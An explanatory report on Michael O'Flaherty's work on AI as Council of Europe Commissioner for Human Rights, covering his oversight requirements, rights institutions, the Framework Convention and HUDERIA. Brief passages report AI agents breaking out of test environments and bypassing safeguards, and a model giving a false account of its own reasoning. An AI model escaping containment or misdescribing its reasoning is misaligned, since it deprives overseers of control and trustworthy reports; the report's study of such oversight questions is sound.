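# Michael O'Flaherty as Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights and his office's work on AI

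## The Commissioner's office and O'Flaherty's route to it

Michael O'Flaherty is an Irish human rights lawyer who has served as the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights since 1 April 2024. The Commissioner visits countries, reports on how they treat people and advises their governments, but cannot order them to act. When O'Flaherty took up the post, he named artificial intelligence (AI), climate change and the rise of hate speech among the significant challenges ahead, according to The Irish Times' *O’Flaherty sets out stall as European human rights commissioner term begins* (2024). He had previously directed the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and governments. He also sat on the United Nations Human Rights Committee and led the drafting of the 2006 Yogyakarta Principles on sexual orientation and gender identity, according to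 a biography from WorldPride Amsterdam.

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the European Union. European states founded it in 1949, and its 46 members include all 27 EU states as well as the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Ukraine and Georgia. The EU makes laws that apply directly inside its member states, such as the EU AI Act of 2024, which sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. The Council of Europe has no comparable legislature and works mainly through treaties and similar agreements. There are more than 160 of these, according to Tech For Good's *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*, and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights. If the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rules that a state has broken the Convention, the state must comply with the ruling. A newer treaty, the Framework Convention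 on AI, opened for signature in September 2024.

### What the Commissioner can and cannot do

Heads of state and government proposed the office at a summit in October 1997, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, created it on 7 May 1999. The Council of Europe's *Draft Resolution (99) 50* (1999) contains the terms of reference that the ministers had before them. The Committee draws up a list of three candidates, and the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from the national parliaments, elects one by a majority of the votes cast. The Commissioner serves six years and cannot be re-elected, and so has little reason to be lenient with the governments that draw up the list. The Assembly elected O'Flaherty in January 2024, so his term runs into 2030.

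The Commissioner may issue recommendations, opinions and reports, but no article of the resolution obliges a state to act on them. States must help the Commissioner to travel and meet people, and must supply information in good time. The ministers specified that this duty to inform must not become a general reporting system. When the Commissioner finds a gap between a country's law and its human rights obligations, the office may help to close it only if the state agrees.

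The office also does not take up individual complaints. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm cannot ask O'Flaherty for a ruling. They have to go to the national courts and then, if they fail there, to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Commissioner may still use such a case as evidence. According to the Council of Europe's account of the mandate, reliable information about violations that individuals have suffered can support wider conclusions and initiatives.

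Much of the work starts with a country visit. In the summer of 2025 O'Flaherty spent five days in the United Kingdom, where he met ministers, parliamentarians, the equality commission and civil society groups. He then published a statement urging the government to end the two-child limit, a rule that stopped many families from claiming certain benefits for a third child. In November he welcomed the government's decision to scrap it. *Annual Activity Report 2025* (O'Flaherty, 2026) records both steps. British campaigners had demanded the same change for years, and the sequence alone does not prove that his advice influenced the decision.

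The Commissioner comes closest to influencing binding law at the Strasbourg Court, where the Convention allows the office to intervene as a third party, with written comments or by speaking at a hearing. The judges can disregard the intervention, but their judgment binds the state, unlike a Commissioner's report.

### The advice O'Flaherty inherited

The office had a position on AI before O'Flaherty arrived. In 2019 his predecessor, Dunja Mijatović, issued *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence: 10 steps to protect Human Rights* as advice to all member states. Three of its ten areas concern rights that AI puts at particular risk: equality and non-discrimination; privacy and data protection; and, under one heading, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and the right to work. In the other seven, Mijatović advised governments to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, consult the public,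 hold private companies to human rights standards and tell people when and how authorities use AI. She also called for independent oversight, remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and better knowledge of AI among officials and the general public.

Of the items on this list, the human rights impact assessment matters most for O'Flaherty's later work. The body responsible for an AI system carries out a structured check of how the system may affect people's rights, first before putting it to use and again while it is running. European law already requires data protection assessments in some cases, but those have a narrower purpose, and a system that handles personal data lawfully can still wrongly refuse people help.

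In the Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (2023), Mijatović reviewed what states had done with the earlier advice. She found that they had followed it only partly and inconsistently. Most had adopted rules for single sectors or single rights. They relied heavily on data protection authorities, which can impose fines but rarely have the mandate or expertise to deal with other kinds of violation. Many had written ethical guidelines on matters that binding human rights law already covers. She particularly objected to these guidelines because, in her view, they weaken legal accountability.

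According to Mijatović, the Netherlands became the first member state, in 2022, to require impact assessments from public bodies that use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and it also required those bodies to publish the results. Twenty-one of the 46 states had an action plan on business and human rights, but few of the plans dealt explicitly with AI. She could find no state that had held a public consultation specifically on AI and human rights, or on the purchase or deployment of a particular AI system. A Swedish equality authority studied government agencies in 2022 and found that they had some idea of the risk of discrimination but did not systematically include it in their risk analyses.

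Some of the firmest evidence in the follow-up comes from court cases, because judges had examined the systems or at least tried to. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague overturned a law that let the Dutch government use a risk model to pick out people it suspected of welfare fraud, finding that the law violated the right to privacy. In the same year a court in Bologna held that a food-delivery company's algorithm discriminated indirectly against riders. The judges there complained that they could not examine the algorithm more closely because the company had not disclosed how it worked. Such cases were few and took several years to reach even a first decision. Mijatović read the small number as a sign that much harm goes unreported. The number alone cannot establish this, but it is plausible, since people cannot complain about an algorithm they do not know exists.

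She recommended that impact assessments be mandatory before and after deployment, and open to the public. She said authorities should not buy a system if they lack the information to assess it properly. She also recommended that courts, regulators and national human rights bodies have the power to compel disclosure, halt the use of a system, and have datasets deleted or systems destroyed if they resulted from unlawful data processing.

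The national bodies Mijatović had in mind include equality bodies, ombudsman offices and national human rights institutions. A national human rights institution is a public body, independent of government, that a state sets up to protect and promote human rights. Mijatović wanted them all involved at nearly every stage, from the design of impact assessments to school campaigns about AI. She had prepared the follow-up in consultation with 30 heads and senior representatives of these bodies, which probably helps explain why it gives them more tasks. She asked states to give them adequate resources but did not estimate the staff or money they would need.

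### What AI users told the Fundamental Rights Agency

O'Flaherty's own agency, FRA, had reached a similar diagnosis in 2020 by asking the people who build, buy and use AI systems. *Getting the Future Right*, with a foreword by O'Flaherty, is based on 91 interviews with public officials and company staff and another 10 with experts from oversight bodies, non-governmental organisations and the legal profession. According to FRA's press release, the analysis drew on real uses of AI in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain. The research focused on social benefits, predictive policing (forecasting where crimes will happen), health services and targeted advertising.

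The European Commission had outlined the principles of a future AI law in a white paper that February but had not yet proposed the law when the study appeared. The study's four areas did not include the general-purpose chatbots of later years. O'Flaherty wrote in the foreword that AI use in the EU was growing but "still in its infancy".

Every interviewee knew that data protection could be an issue. Most also accepted that AI in general might discriminate, but only a few believed that their own system could. A common misconception was that a system cannot discriminate if it isn't given data on a person's sex, age or ethnic origin. Other data can stand in for the missing attribute, as a postcode may for ethnic origin. Organisations that had assessed their systems in advance had looked mainly at technical questions. Some private-sector interviewees thought that checking for effects on rights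 was their clients' job.

In social benefits, interviewees could name only one kind of decision that was fully automated; people reviewed the rest. Public officials stressed the importance of this review but rarely described what it involved, or what reviewers looked at besides the machine's output. Interviews of this kind cannot show whether a reviewer reopened the file or only approved a score, and both count as human review. Some companies avoided complex methods for certain decisions because they could not have explained the results.

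The agency's advice consisted of six opinions. It said EU lawmakers should consider the full range of fundamental rights when they legislate on AI, and should consider requiring public bodies and private companies to assess a system's impact before anyone uses it. Governments should give oversight bodies the money and skills to deal with AI, and should fund research into discrimination. Data protection authorities should clarify what "automated decision making" and "human review" mean in EU law. Finally, lawmakers could require organisations to give people who seek redress information about how a system reached its decision. The repeated "consider" is cautious wording typical of an EU agency, and Mijatović dropped it three years later. But FRA's advice on impact assessments covered more organisations than hers, since the stand-alone procedure she proposed was for public authorities.

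About a hundred interviews in five countries cannot show how common any of these habits were. The interviewees were also describing their own employers' systems, so their accounts are probably too favourable.

### First positions in office

When O'Flaherty reached Strasbourg, Ukraine was a more urgent concern for him than AI. "I'm focusing on Ukraine," he said in an interview at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2024. But that October, The Irish Times reported, he had told the annual conference of the European Law Institute in Dublin that the consequences of putting AI instead of humans at the centre of judicial decision-making were "frankly terrifying". His reasons were that the demand for AI comes from a wish for efficiency and speed more than for better outcomes, and that the systems have repeatedly worked from wrong data and produced wrong results.

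Ireland's Attorney General, Rossa Fanning, took a similar view on the same panel, but for a different reason. Fanning granted that a computer could digest thousands of sentencing decisions and place a new case on the scale in quite a sophisticated way. But he argued that people expect a court to have a person who listens to their story and exercises humane judgment, and that they will not accept the outcome without that. Fanning's argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, so it supports a lasting policy of keeping the human at the centre better than O'Flaherty's objection about bad data, which loses force as data and systems improve.

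In Dublin, O'Flaherty also called the EU AI Act "good as far as it goes". He said it regulates a market and leaves gaps, including the private, security and defence sectors. He described regulation across countries as a "sort of chaos".

He was more reserved about the Act in the Lisbon interview, which appears in *AI could transform our world but has enormous risks* (Walsh, 2024). The Act had been in force since 1 August, and O'Flaherty thought it "way too early" to judge how it would operate in practice. This is compatible with what he had said in Dublin, since one can know what a law leaves out before knowing how well it handles what it covers. He was enthusiastic about the benefits of AI for medicine and the environment, and listed discrimination, disinformation, weapons and use in the justice sector among the risks. He said "the most obvious guardrail is honouring the human rights commitments"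 that states have already made.

This position is appealing because governments need not wait for new law before they act, but the old commitments are very general. Marko Bošnjak, then president of the Strasbourg Court, had pointed out in Dublin that the Convention does not directly address AI, although he was confident that the judges would find ways to apply it. They would still have to work out, case by case, what a right to privacy or a fair trial requires of a particular system. O'Flaherty has tried to do this in more general terms by promoting the Framework Convention and drawing up seven requirements for the oversight of AI.

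### AI in the office's work in 2025

O'Flaherty lists AI among the priorities that guided his country work in 2025, but his annual report suggests otherwise. It covers visits to nine countries, on subjects such as border control, the treatment of Roma, the policing of protests and child poverty. None of the visits focused on AI, and none of the memoranda, letters and statements to individual countries that he summarises deals with it. The one exception among his meetings with national governments was on 11 November, when he discussed AI literacy in schools with Portugal's education minister, Fernando Alexandre.

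O'Flaherty used his powers to advise and to convene people. In May 2025 he held a two-day discussion of emerging AI technologies with experts from several disciplines. In October he published his Chair's notes, which summarize the discussion but do not necessarily represent his own policy. In November he consulted civil society groups in Paris on the governance of generative AI.

His own best-documented advice from that year comes from a speech to the European Dialogue on Internet Governance on 12 May. He urged states to ratify the Framework Convention quickly and called for full enforcement of EU legislation. He also asked industry for stronger self-regulation and recommended good tools for human rights impact assessment. He gave the example of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for working out how an AI system could harm people's rights, democratic processes or the rule of law. In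 October he told data protection and law enforcement specialists at a Europol conference in Valletta that police use of AI needs human and regulatory oversight, strong institutions and transparency.

O'Flaherty addressed his AI advice to states and companies in general. He did not single out a government's benefits algorithm or a police force's facial recognition system and tell the authorities what to change, although his mandate would have allowed it. He was more specific in his country work. After visiting Georgia in January 2025, for example, he recommended that the police wear identifiable uniforms, and anyone can check whether they do.

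O'Flaherty intervened in four cases before the European Court of Human Rights in 2025, all in the Grand Chamber, its largest formation. Three concerned allegations that Poland, Latvia and Lithuania had sent asylum seekers back to Belarus without examining their circumstances. At the hearings he described conditions at each border and urged the judges to give clear guidance on the ban on returning people to torture. In the fourth case he submitted written comments on Georgia's law against foreign influence. He could also intervene in a case about AI, and such cases are likely. The Court has already ruled on the use of facial recognition to track down a Russian activist, and O'Flaherty said in Dublin that he expected the judges to have to decide whether European states regulate AI effectively.

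## O'Flaherty's seven requirements for AI oversight

O'Flaherty gave the fullest account of his position on AI in London on 15 December 2025, at a conference the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly organised with the UK Parliament. His keynote, *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (O'Flaherty, 2025), lists seven requirements for effective oversight.

O'Flaherty began by arguing that the European Convention on Human Rights, data protection law, consumer law and the rules of many individual sectors already apply to AI. He added that states have a legal duty to protect people from its risks. This duty matters because most AI comes from private companies, which are not parties to human rights treaties. Under the Convention, a state must respect rights itself and take reasonable steps to stop others from violating them, so a government that leaves a harmful product unregulated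 can be in breach. O'Flaherty still wanted new rules to fill specific gaps in existing law and make the whole coherent, and he cited the Framework Convention and the EU AI Act as attempts to do so.

He spent only a few sentences on most of the seven requirements, so an example helps show how they apply. This one is invented, but the British public sector does use AI to detect benefit fraud, as Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Suppose a benefits agency buys software that gives each of its 100,000 claimants a risk score, and caseworkers investigate the people with high scores. Of the 1,000 claimants who are committing fraud, the software flags 700. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claimants, or 4,950 people, so only about one in eight flagged people is committing fraud.

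### Scope, breadth of risk and testing

O'Flaherty's first requirement is that regulation cover the right systems. He wants a broad definition of AI, rules for both public bodies and companies, and oversight of security and military uses. He thinks Europe has more or less achieved the definition, is "not so good" at covering both sectors, and is bad at overseeing security and military uses, which governments have mostly kept out of their AI laws.

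For the benefits agency, the definition of AI matters because a fraud score may come from a fairly simple statistical formula. Under a narrow definition, the agency could claim that it does not use AI. Legal duties need to cover private companies too, because the supplier chose the training data and built the model. If only the agency has these duties, the people best placed to correct a fault have no obligation to do so.

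O'Flaherty also wants oversight to cover every kind of risk to human well-being, and he called Europe's record on this patchy. He said the list of known risks had grown over 15 to 20 years, from privacy to discrimination and disinformation, and then to autonomous decisions, the environment, jobs and people's sense of identity. To cover them all, he uses human rights treaties as a map. This works well for the wrongly flagged claimants. A regulator who looked only at data protection might find nothing wrong, while one who worked through the Convention would also ask about discrimination, fair procedure and the loss of income, since the Strasbourg Court can treat a benefit to which someone is legally entitled as a possession. The Convention is less helpful for some of the newer risks on his list. It contains no right to work or to a healthy environment, so a regulator would need other treaties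 for those.

Next, O'Flaherty wants checks throughout a system's life on whether it respects human rights. He said this was proving very difficult and that both governments and industry were asking for help, and he recommended HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method. The checks are difficult partly because an overall error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose a fifth of honest claimants belong to an ethnic minority. If the software wrongly flags 10% of them and 3.75% of the other honest claimants, the overall error rate is 5%, and an agency that holds no data on ethnic origin cannot see the difference. A system that does well before launch also needs to be checked again later, because the benefit rules and the people who claim will change.

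EU lawmakers changed the rules on such checks in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. The amended AI Act allows organisations to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias if they meet conditions that include securing the data and later deleting it. A coalition of campaign groups objects in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that this will make the use of such data in AI development normal rather than exceptional. The worry is reasonable, but the benefits agency probably could not discover the gap between 10% and 3.75% unless it or an outside auditor held the data.

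The coalition has a stronger point about impact assessments. The amended Act still requires deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but lets them refer to a data protection assessment where the two overlap. EDRi and its partners fear that some deployers will cite the data protection assessment and skip the rest. The agency could then carefully assess who may open a claimant's file without examining who is wrongly accused because of the software.

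### National human rights institutions as AI overseers

O'Flaherty's fourth requirement is strong regulators with a clear mandate, enough money and the necessary expertise. He described their development across Europe as "very uneven" and thought expertise was the greatest challenge, because few regulators can judge the whole range of effects on human dignity and well-being. His solution, which he considered easy, was for states to make their national human rights institutions part of AI oversight. He applauded Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark for having done so.

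The proposal is attractive because these institutions already exist, are independent of government, and have staff who know discrimination law better than a product safety inspector does. But "building in" can mean anything from giving them a seat on a committee to giving them the power to switch a system off.

Inside the EU, public bodies that supervise or enforce fundamental rights get access to information about AI systems mainly through Article 77 of the AI Act. Its original text, which Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2024) reproduce in *Article 77 Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights*, let these bodies request any documentation that exists under the Act for high-risk systems in certain listed fields, provided they needed it for their work. They had to inform the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act. If the documents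 are not enough, they can ask that regulator to arrange a technical test, as the law firm William Fry explains in *Ireland designates nine authorities to safeguard fundamental rights*.

Ireland named its Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) as one of nine such bodies in October 2024. O'Flaherty praised the country 14 months later, before the new powers had started. They were due to start in August 2026. A bill to implement the AI Act in Ireland would give IHREC's role a basis in national law, but IHREC's *Key Developments in Human Rights and Equality for Ireland* (2026), which reviews the year to August 2026, still described that role as "imminent".

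In November 2024, the Dutch government published a provisional list of authorities that protect fundamental rights (Eerste Kamer, *Lijst met vastgestelde autoriteiten ter bescherming van de grondrechten*, 2024). It names the national human rights institute as the authority for fundamental rights in the broad sense. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025) has since published an overview of the AI Act's rights protections and its own role in supervision. *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes a draft Dutch law that would give heavier powers to market surveillance authorities, which could fine companies, suspend or prohibit a system, and order its withdrawal from the market.

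O'Flaherty did not say what Denmark had done. The AI bill that the Danish parliament adopted in May 2025 divided market surveillance among the Agency for Digital Government, the Data Protection Agency and the Court Administration, according to Horten's *New bill on designation of national competent authorities*. None of these bodies is a human rights institution, so the Danish Institute for Human Rights would have to get any role under Article 77 separately. O'Flaherty's count of three may also be too low, because Austria's government lists the Austrian Ombudsman Board, the country's national human rights institution, among its Article 77 bodies in Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*.

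The institutions in Ireland and the Netherlands have gained a right to request documents and tests. This right is useful, but it does not include the power to halt a system, which Mijatović had wanted them to have.

Funding is a more immediate problem. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked all nine Irish bodies what they had received for the new work. The seven that replied, including IHREC, said they had received no extra funding, according to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*. Some had heard that the government did not intend to provide any. IHREC has asked for "dedicated, ring-fenced, multi-year funding". In May 2026 it told an Irish parliamentary committee that the planned system risked being under-resourced and, because ministers would control the new AI Office, not independent enough, according to IHREC's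 *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026).

IHREC is also concerned about access to technical expertise. This complicates O'Flaherty's argument, since he offered these institutions as the answer to a shortage of expertise. Their human rights lawyers can explain why a 10% error rate for one group and 3.75% for another may be unlawful discrimination, but someone else has to extract the two figures from the software. An institution without its own engineers will depend on the market surveillance authority to do it.

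The Digital Omnibus has weakened the position further. According to IHREC, it changes how rights bodies obtain information. It also postpones the main duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and public services from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and EDRi gives August 2030 as the deadline for public authorities covered by the Act's transitional rules. Article 77 covers documentation created under the Act, so until the duty to write it applies, an institution may have a right to request documents that nobody has had to produce. If the benefits agency in the example already had its software, its claimants could have to wait until 2030 for that duty to apply.

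O'Flaherty's idea is still a good one. Naming an existing institution requires almost nothing of a government, which is probably one reason some governments have done no more than that.

### Remedies and human control

O'Flaherty wants a remedy for people whose rights a system has violated, and he again called progress patchy. He said that people do not know they can seek redress, and that those who do know struggle to get it. A wrongly flagged claimant may not even have reason to suspect that software was involved, if the agency writes only that it is reviewing the claim. A workable remedy would start with a letter that discloses the flag and the main reasons for it, and the agency would continue payments until a caseworker had looked into the case.

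Individual appeals are also limited because a tribunal can restore one person's benefit without changing the software or helping the other 4,949 people it wrongly flagged. To correct the model, someone must be able to bring a case about the pattern of errors. Equality bodies and human rights institutions are well placed to do so, if the law allows it.

O'Flaherty said that humans must always be in charge and that a machine may never work without oversight. He did not rate Europe's performance on this point, but he said the past year had shown that not all human oversight is adequate. The people responsible need to be "smart, empowered, and enabled", and they must not see the machine as a friend.

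That trap is a real risk with chatbots. A caseworker is unlikely to see a risk score as a friend, but may defer to it because it appears objective, there are many files to get through, and nobody gets into trouble for agreeing with it. FRA's interviews could not show how often reviewers do this.

The share of flags that caseworkers uphold is a simple check on whether they are investigating properly, and the agency could publish it every year. In the example, seven out of eight flags are wrong, so caseworkers who investigate properly should clear most of the people they see. If they uphold nine flags out of ten, they are approving scores rather than reviewing them. This check works for a system that produces a few thousand flags which people examine one at a time. It is much harder to apply to AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions by themselves, because a person cannot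 approve each step without losing most of the speed that made the agent worth using. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, refers to recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. O'Flaherty's rule applies to these systems too, but he did not explain how anyone would follow it.

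### How much access to an algorithm is enough?

O'Flaherty's last requirement was algorithmic transparency, which he called critical to every other part of oversight. He accused large parts of the industry of using "smoke and mirrors" and rejected the idea that an algorithm is a magic box. "We can gain enough access to the algorithms to ensure oversight and control," he said. Whether enough access is possible depends on what it is for.

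A regulator seeking documents, training data and test results faces mostly legal and commercial obstacles. A judge or a legislature can overcome the kind of secrecy that hampered the court in Bologna. An auditor can also test a system without understanding how it works internally. For the fraud software, the auditor could submit pairs of invented claims that differ only in the postcode and compare the scores. If the software uses a simple formula, the auditor can calculate how much each fact about a claimant added to the score.

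Explaining why a large language model gave a particular answer is harder. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called AI systems opaque and used the term "black box", which is closer to the industry's description than to O'Flaherty's. Research from the AI company Anthropic supports the committee. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, traced the internal steps by which one of the company's models reached its answers. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one test, the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, as taught in school.

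These researchers had complete access to the model, which a regulator would rarely have, and still could not explain most of its answers. They studied a single model in early 2025, and the tools have probably improved since. But the addition test shows that a model can give a plausible but wrong account of its own reasoning.

O'Flaherty's claim holds for whether a system treats people fairly overall, and for simple systems it also holds for individual decisions. It is too strong for large language models. If the benefits agency used such a model to read claimants' files and flag suspicious cases with written reasons, those reasons might not be the ones that produced the flag. The agency could still treat people lawfully, but a caseworker would have to decide from the evidence in the file and give reasons that do not depend on the model's.

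### The UK inquiry he praised

In London, O'Flaherty recommended the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry, then under way, as a precedent for other parliaments. The committee, which has members from both Houses and several parties, had started the inquiry in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions, held ten evidence sessions and published its report on 14 September 2026.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that British law does not protect people adequately. According to its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), the laws that could apply to AI do so mainly when someone uses a system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to block it. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced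 models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee had heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about software that selects workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

The most important of the report's 20 formal recommendations is a dedicated AI bill. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and everyone in the supply chain would have to take care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions and, much like O'Flaherty, considers a "human in the loop" insufficient on its own.

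The committee differed from O'Flaherty on two points. It wants Parliament to ban some uses of AI outright, and by Rijo's account the ban would extend to developing very powerful systems that could cause widespread serious harm and escape human control. O'Flaherty had not asked for this in London. The committee's main proposal is a single new AI regulator with the power to impose sanctions, whereas he would build existing human rights institutions into the system. The two ideas are compatible, and the new regulator would need human rights expertise. But it would also need funding, and the UK already has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI. Regulators told the committee in February 2026 that they needed more money as well as closer cooperation, as Computer Weekly reported in *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

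The government had two months to respond. It missed the 14 November deadline and had still not replied by 1 December, when Open Rights Group published its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and academics urged the prime minister to introduce a bill. The closest thing to an answer is a letter the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), sent to a different committee on 23 September, which said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers had promised legislation for the most powerful AI models in July 2024.

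## The AI treaty he wants ratified, and what it leaves out

In his London speech, O'Flaherty called the Framework Convention groundbreaking but warned that it "comes to nothing" until states ratify it. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, and by late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it.

The Council of Europe's members negotiated the treaty from 2022 to March 2024, together with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

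### What a state agrees to do

States that join the treaty must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) creates no new human rights. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the purpose is to apply states' existing obligations to AI. Most of the articles require states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that considers its discrimination law good enough for AI can leave it unchanged. Some of the measures can be non-binding guidance.

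The principles cover dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. The treaty gives most of them a sentence or two. For example, states must have "adequate" transparency rules suited to the context and the risk. The benefits agency from the earlier example could not work out from that whether its letters have to mention the fraud score.

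The article on remedies is more useful to the agency's claimants. States must ensure that information about any AI system that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies. Affected people should get it too, "where appropriate and applicable", in enough detail to contest a decision. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. But the right to contest covers only decisions that a system made or "substantially informed", and each state decides what that phrase means. A government could argue that a fraud score only starts an investigation and that the caseworker makes the decision.

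States must also identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, and keep doing so throughout each system's life. Where appropriate, they must require tests before first use and after major changes. Each state must name at least one independent body to oversee compliance and give it the powers, expertise and resources it needs. If that body is not part of the country's existing human rights structures, the state must promote cooperation between the two where practicable. This duty to promote cooperation is weaker than O'Flaherty's proposal to build national human rights institutions into the oversight system, but the requirement to provide resources would help an institution that has been given new tasks without extra money.

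International supervision is light. Representatives of the states that have joined, and of the EU, will meet as the Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and propose amendments. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on what it has done. The Conference cannot fine a government or hear a complaint from an individual. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty could still help individuals indirectly, because judges at the Strasbourg Court often consult other treaties when they interpret the European Convention on Human Rights.

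### How HUDERIA works

The treaty requires states to manage risk but contains no method for doing so. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which drafted the treaty, adopted a method on 28 November 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*. States do not have to use it, and eucrim's *Council of Europe Publishes Aid for AI Impact Assessments* points out that it is not meant as an aid to interpreting the treaty. An agency that completes every step therefore has no guarantee that it has met its legal duties.

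HUDERIA has four parts, followed by regular reviews. The outline in the Council of Europe's consolidated edition divides the first part, context-based risk analysis, into scoping, risk factors, mapping and triage. The benefits agency would first describe what the software is for, what data it uses and whom it affects. It would then look for features of the software and its setting that make harm more likely, such as training data from past investigations that focused on certain neighbourhoods. Next it would list the rights at stake. In triage, it would decide how much further assessment the system needs. The agency should also ask at this stage whether AI is an appropriate solution.

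The second part is stakeholder engagement. According to DataGuidance, it is meant to identify more fully who may be affected and to check the expected harms and remedies against what these people know. For example, claimants and welfare advisers could tell the agency that a two-week interruption in payments would put some tenants in arrears.

In the third part, the agency assesses the scale, scope, probability and reversibility of each possible impact. Jordi Ascensi-Sala, the head of Andorra's delegation to the drafting committee, named these criteria at a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). In the example, the scope is 4,950 wrongly flagged people and the probability for an honest claimant is 5%. The scale depends on whether the agency stops payments during an investigation. Reversibility is easy to overestimate, since the agency can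 repay the money later but cannot return a flat that a claimant has lost in the meantime.

The fourth part is a mitigation plan. For a recruitment system that is biased against certain groups, the plan may include adjusting the algorithm or adding human controls, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact*. The benefits agency's plan could include continuing payments during an investigation. The agency would also review the whole assessment regularly.

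HUDERIA's main strength is that it makes an organisation ask about the people affected before it asks about accuracy. Its weakness is that it leaves enough discretion for two agencies with the same software to fill in the same forms and reach opposite conclusions without breaking a rule.

The supporting tools are also unfinished. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (February 2026) announced that ministers had approved detailed resources for the first part, but the Ministers' Deputies' formal decision records only that they "took note" of them. Participants in a later workshop discussed an online tool and the needs of private companies, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*.

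### The choice over private companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so a supplier that runs fraud software for a benefits agency is covered. For all other private activity, such as a bank's credit scoring or an employer's screening of job applications, states can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary. Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

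The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three such declarations. Norway declared that it will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. The EU said it will do the same for companies that sell, provide or use AI systems in the Union by implementing the AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any.

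Norway's commitment is the broadest, but it leaves open which Norwegian laws will fulfil it. The EU's is the easiest to check because it names a law with detailed duties and penalties. It also depends on that law, though, and most of the law's duties concern high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus has postponed many of those duties. Ukraine has promised the least. If an employer's AI unfairly rejects a job applicant, Norway will have to ensure that the applicant can get information and complain. Ukraine could respond with a voluntary code of conduct, although as a candidate for EU membership it will have to adopt the AI Act before it joins.

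### What Mijatović asked for and what states agreed

Mijatović had tried to prevent this outcome. As negotiations reached their final stage, she asked in a statement on the Council of Europe's website that states be required to create laws protecting people against violations by both public bodies and companies. She said any exemption should have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. She also wanted clear criteria for identifying and banning unacceptable uses of AI in all participating states, and an explicit right to human review of automated decisions.

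She got little of this in binding form. The final text covers companies, but a state can meet its duty with voluntary measures. It contains no common criteria for bans. Each state must assess whether it needs a ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, and can conclude that it doesn't. Human review appears only in the explanatory report, as an example of a safeguard, and that report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. States remain bound by their existing human rights obligations when they use AI for national security, but they don't have to show that it is necessary to exempt a particular system from the treaty.

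Campaigners criticised the treaty more harshly. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) describes it as so full of exceptions that it makes a mockery of the claim to protect rights. It quotes the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which had followed the negotiations and complained that calls to avoid double standards for the public and private sectors were "blatantly ignored". Access Now considers Israel's signature the worst example of such a double standard, because Israel was using AI to select targets in Gaza.

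Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation, defended the treaty in a personal capacity at the panel that Digital Watch recorded. He said that the negotiators had about a year and a half, and that precise rules take longer to agree than principles. They also wanted countries outside Europe to be able to join, which meant accommodating more interests. Finke admitted that the treaty is not perfect and called it a starting point that national legislators and further work in Strasbourg would make more specific.

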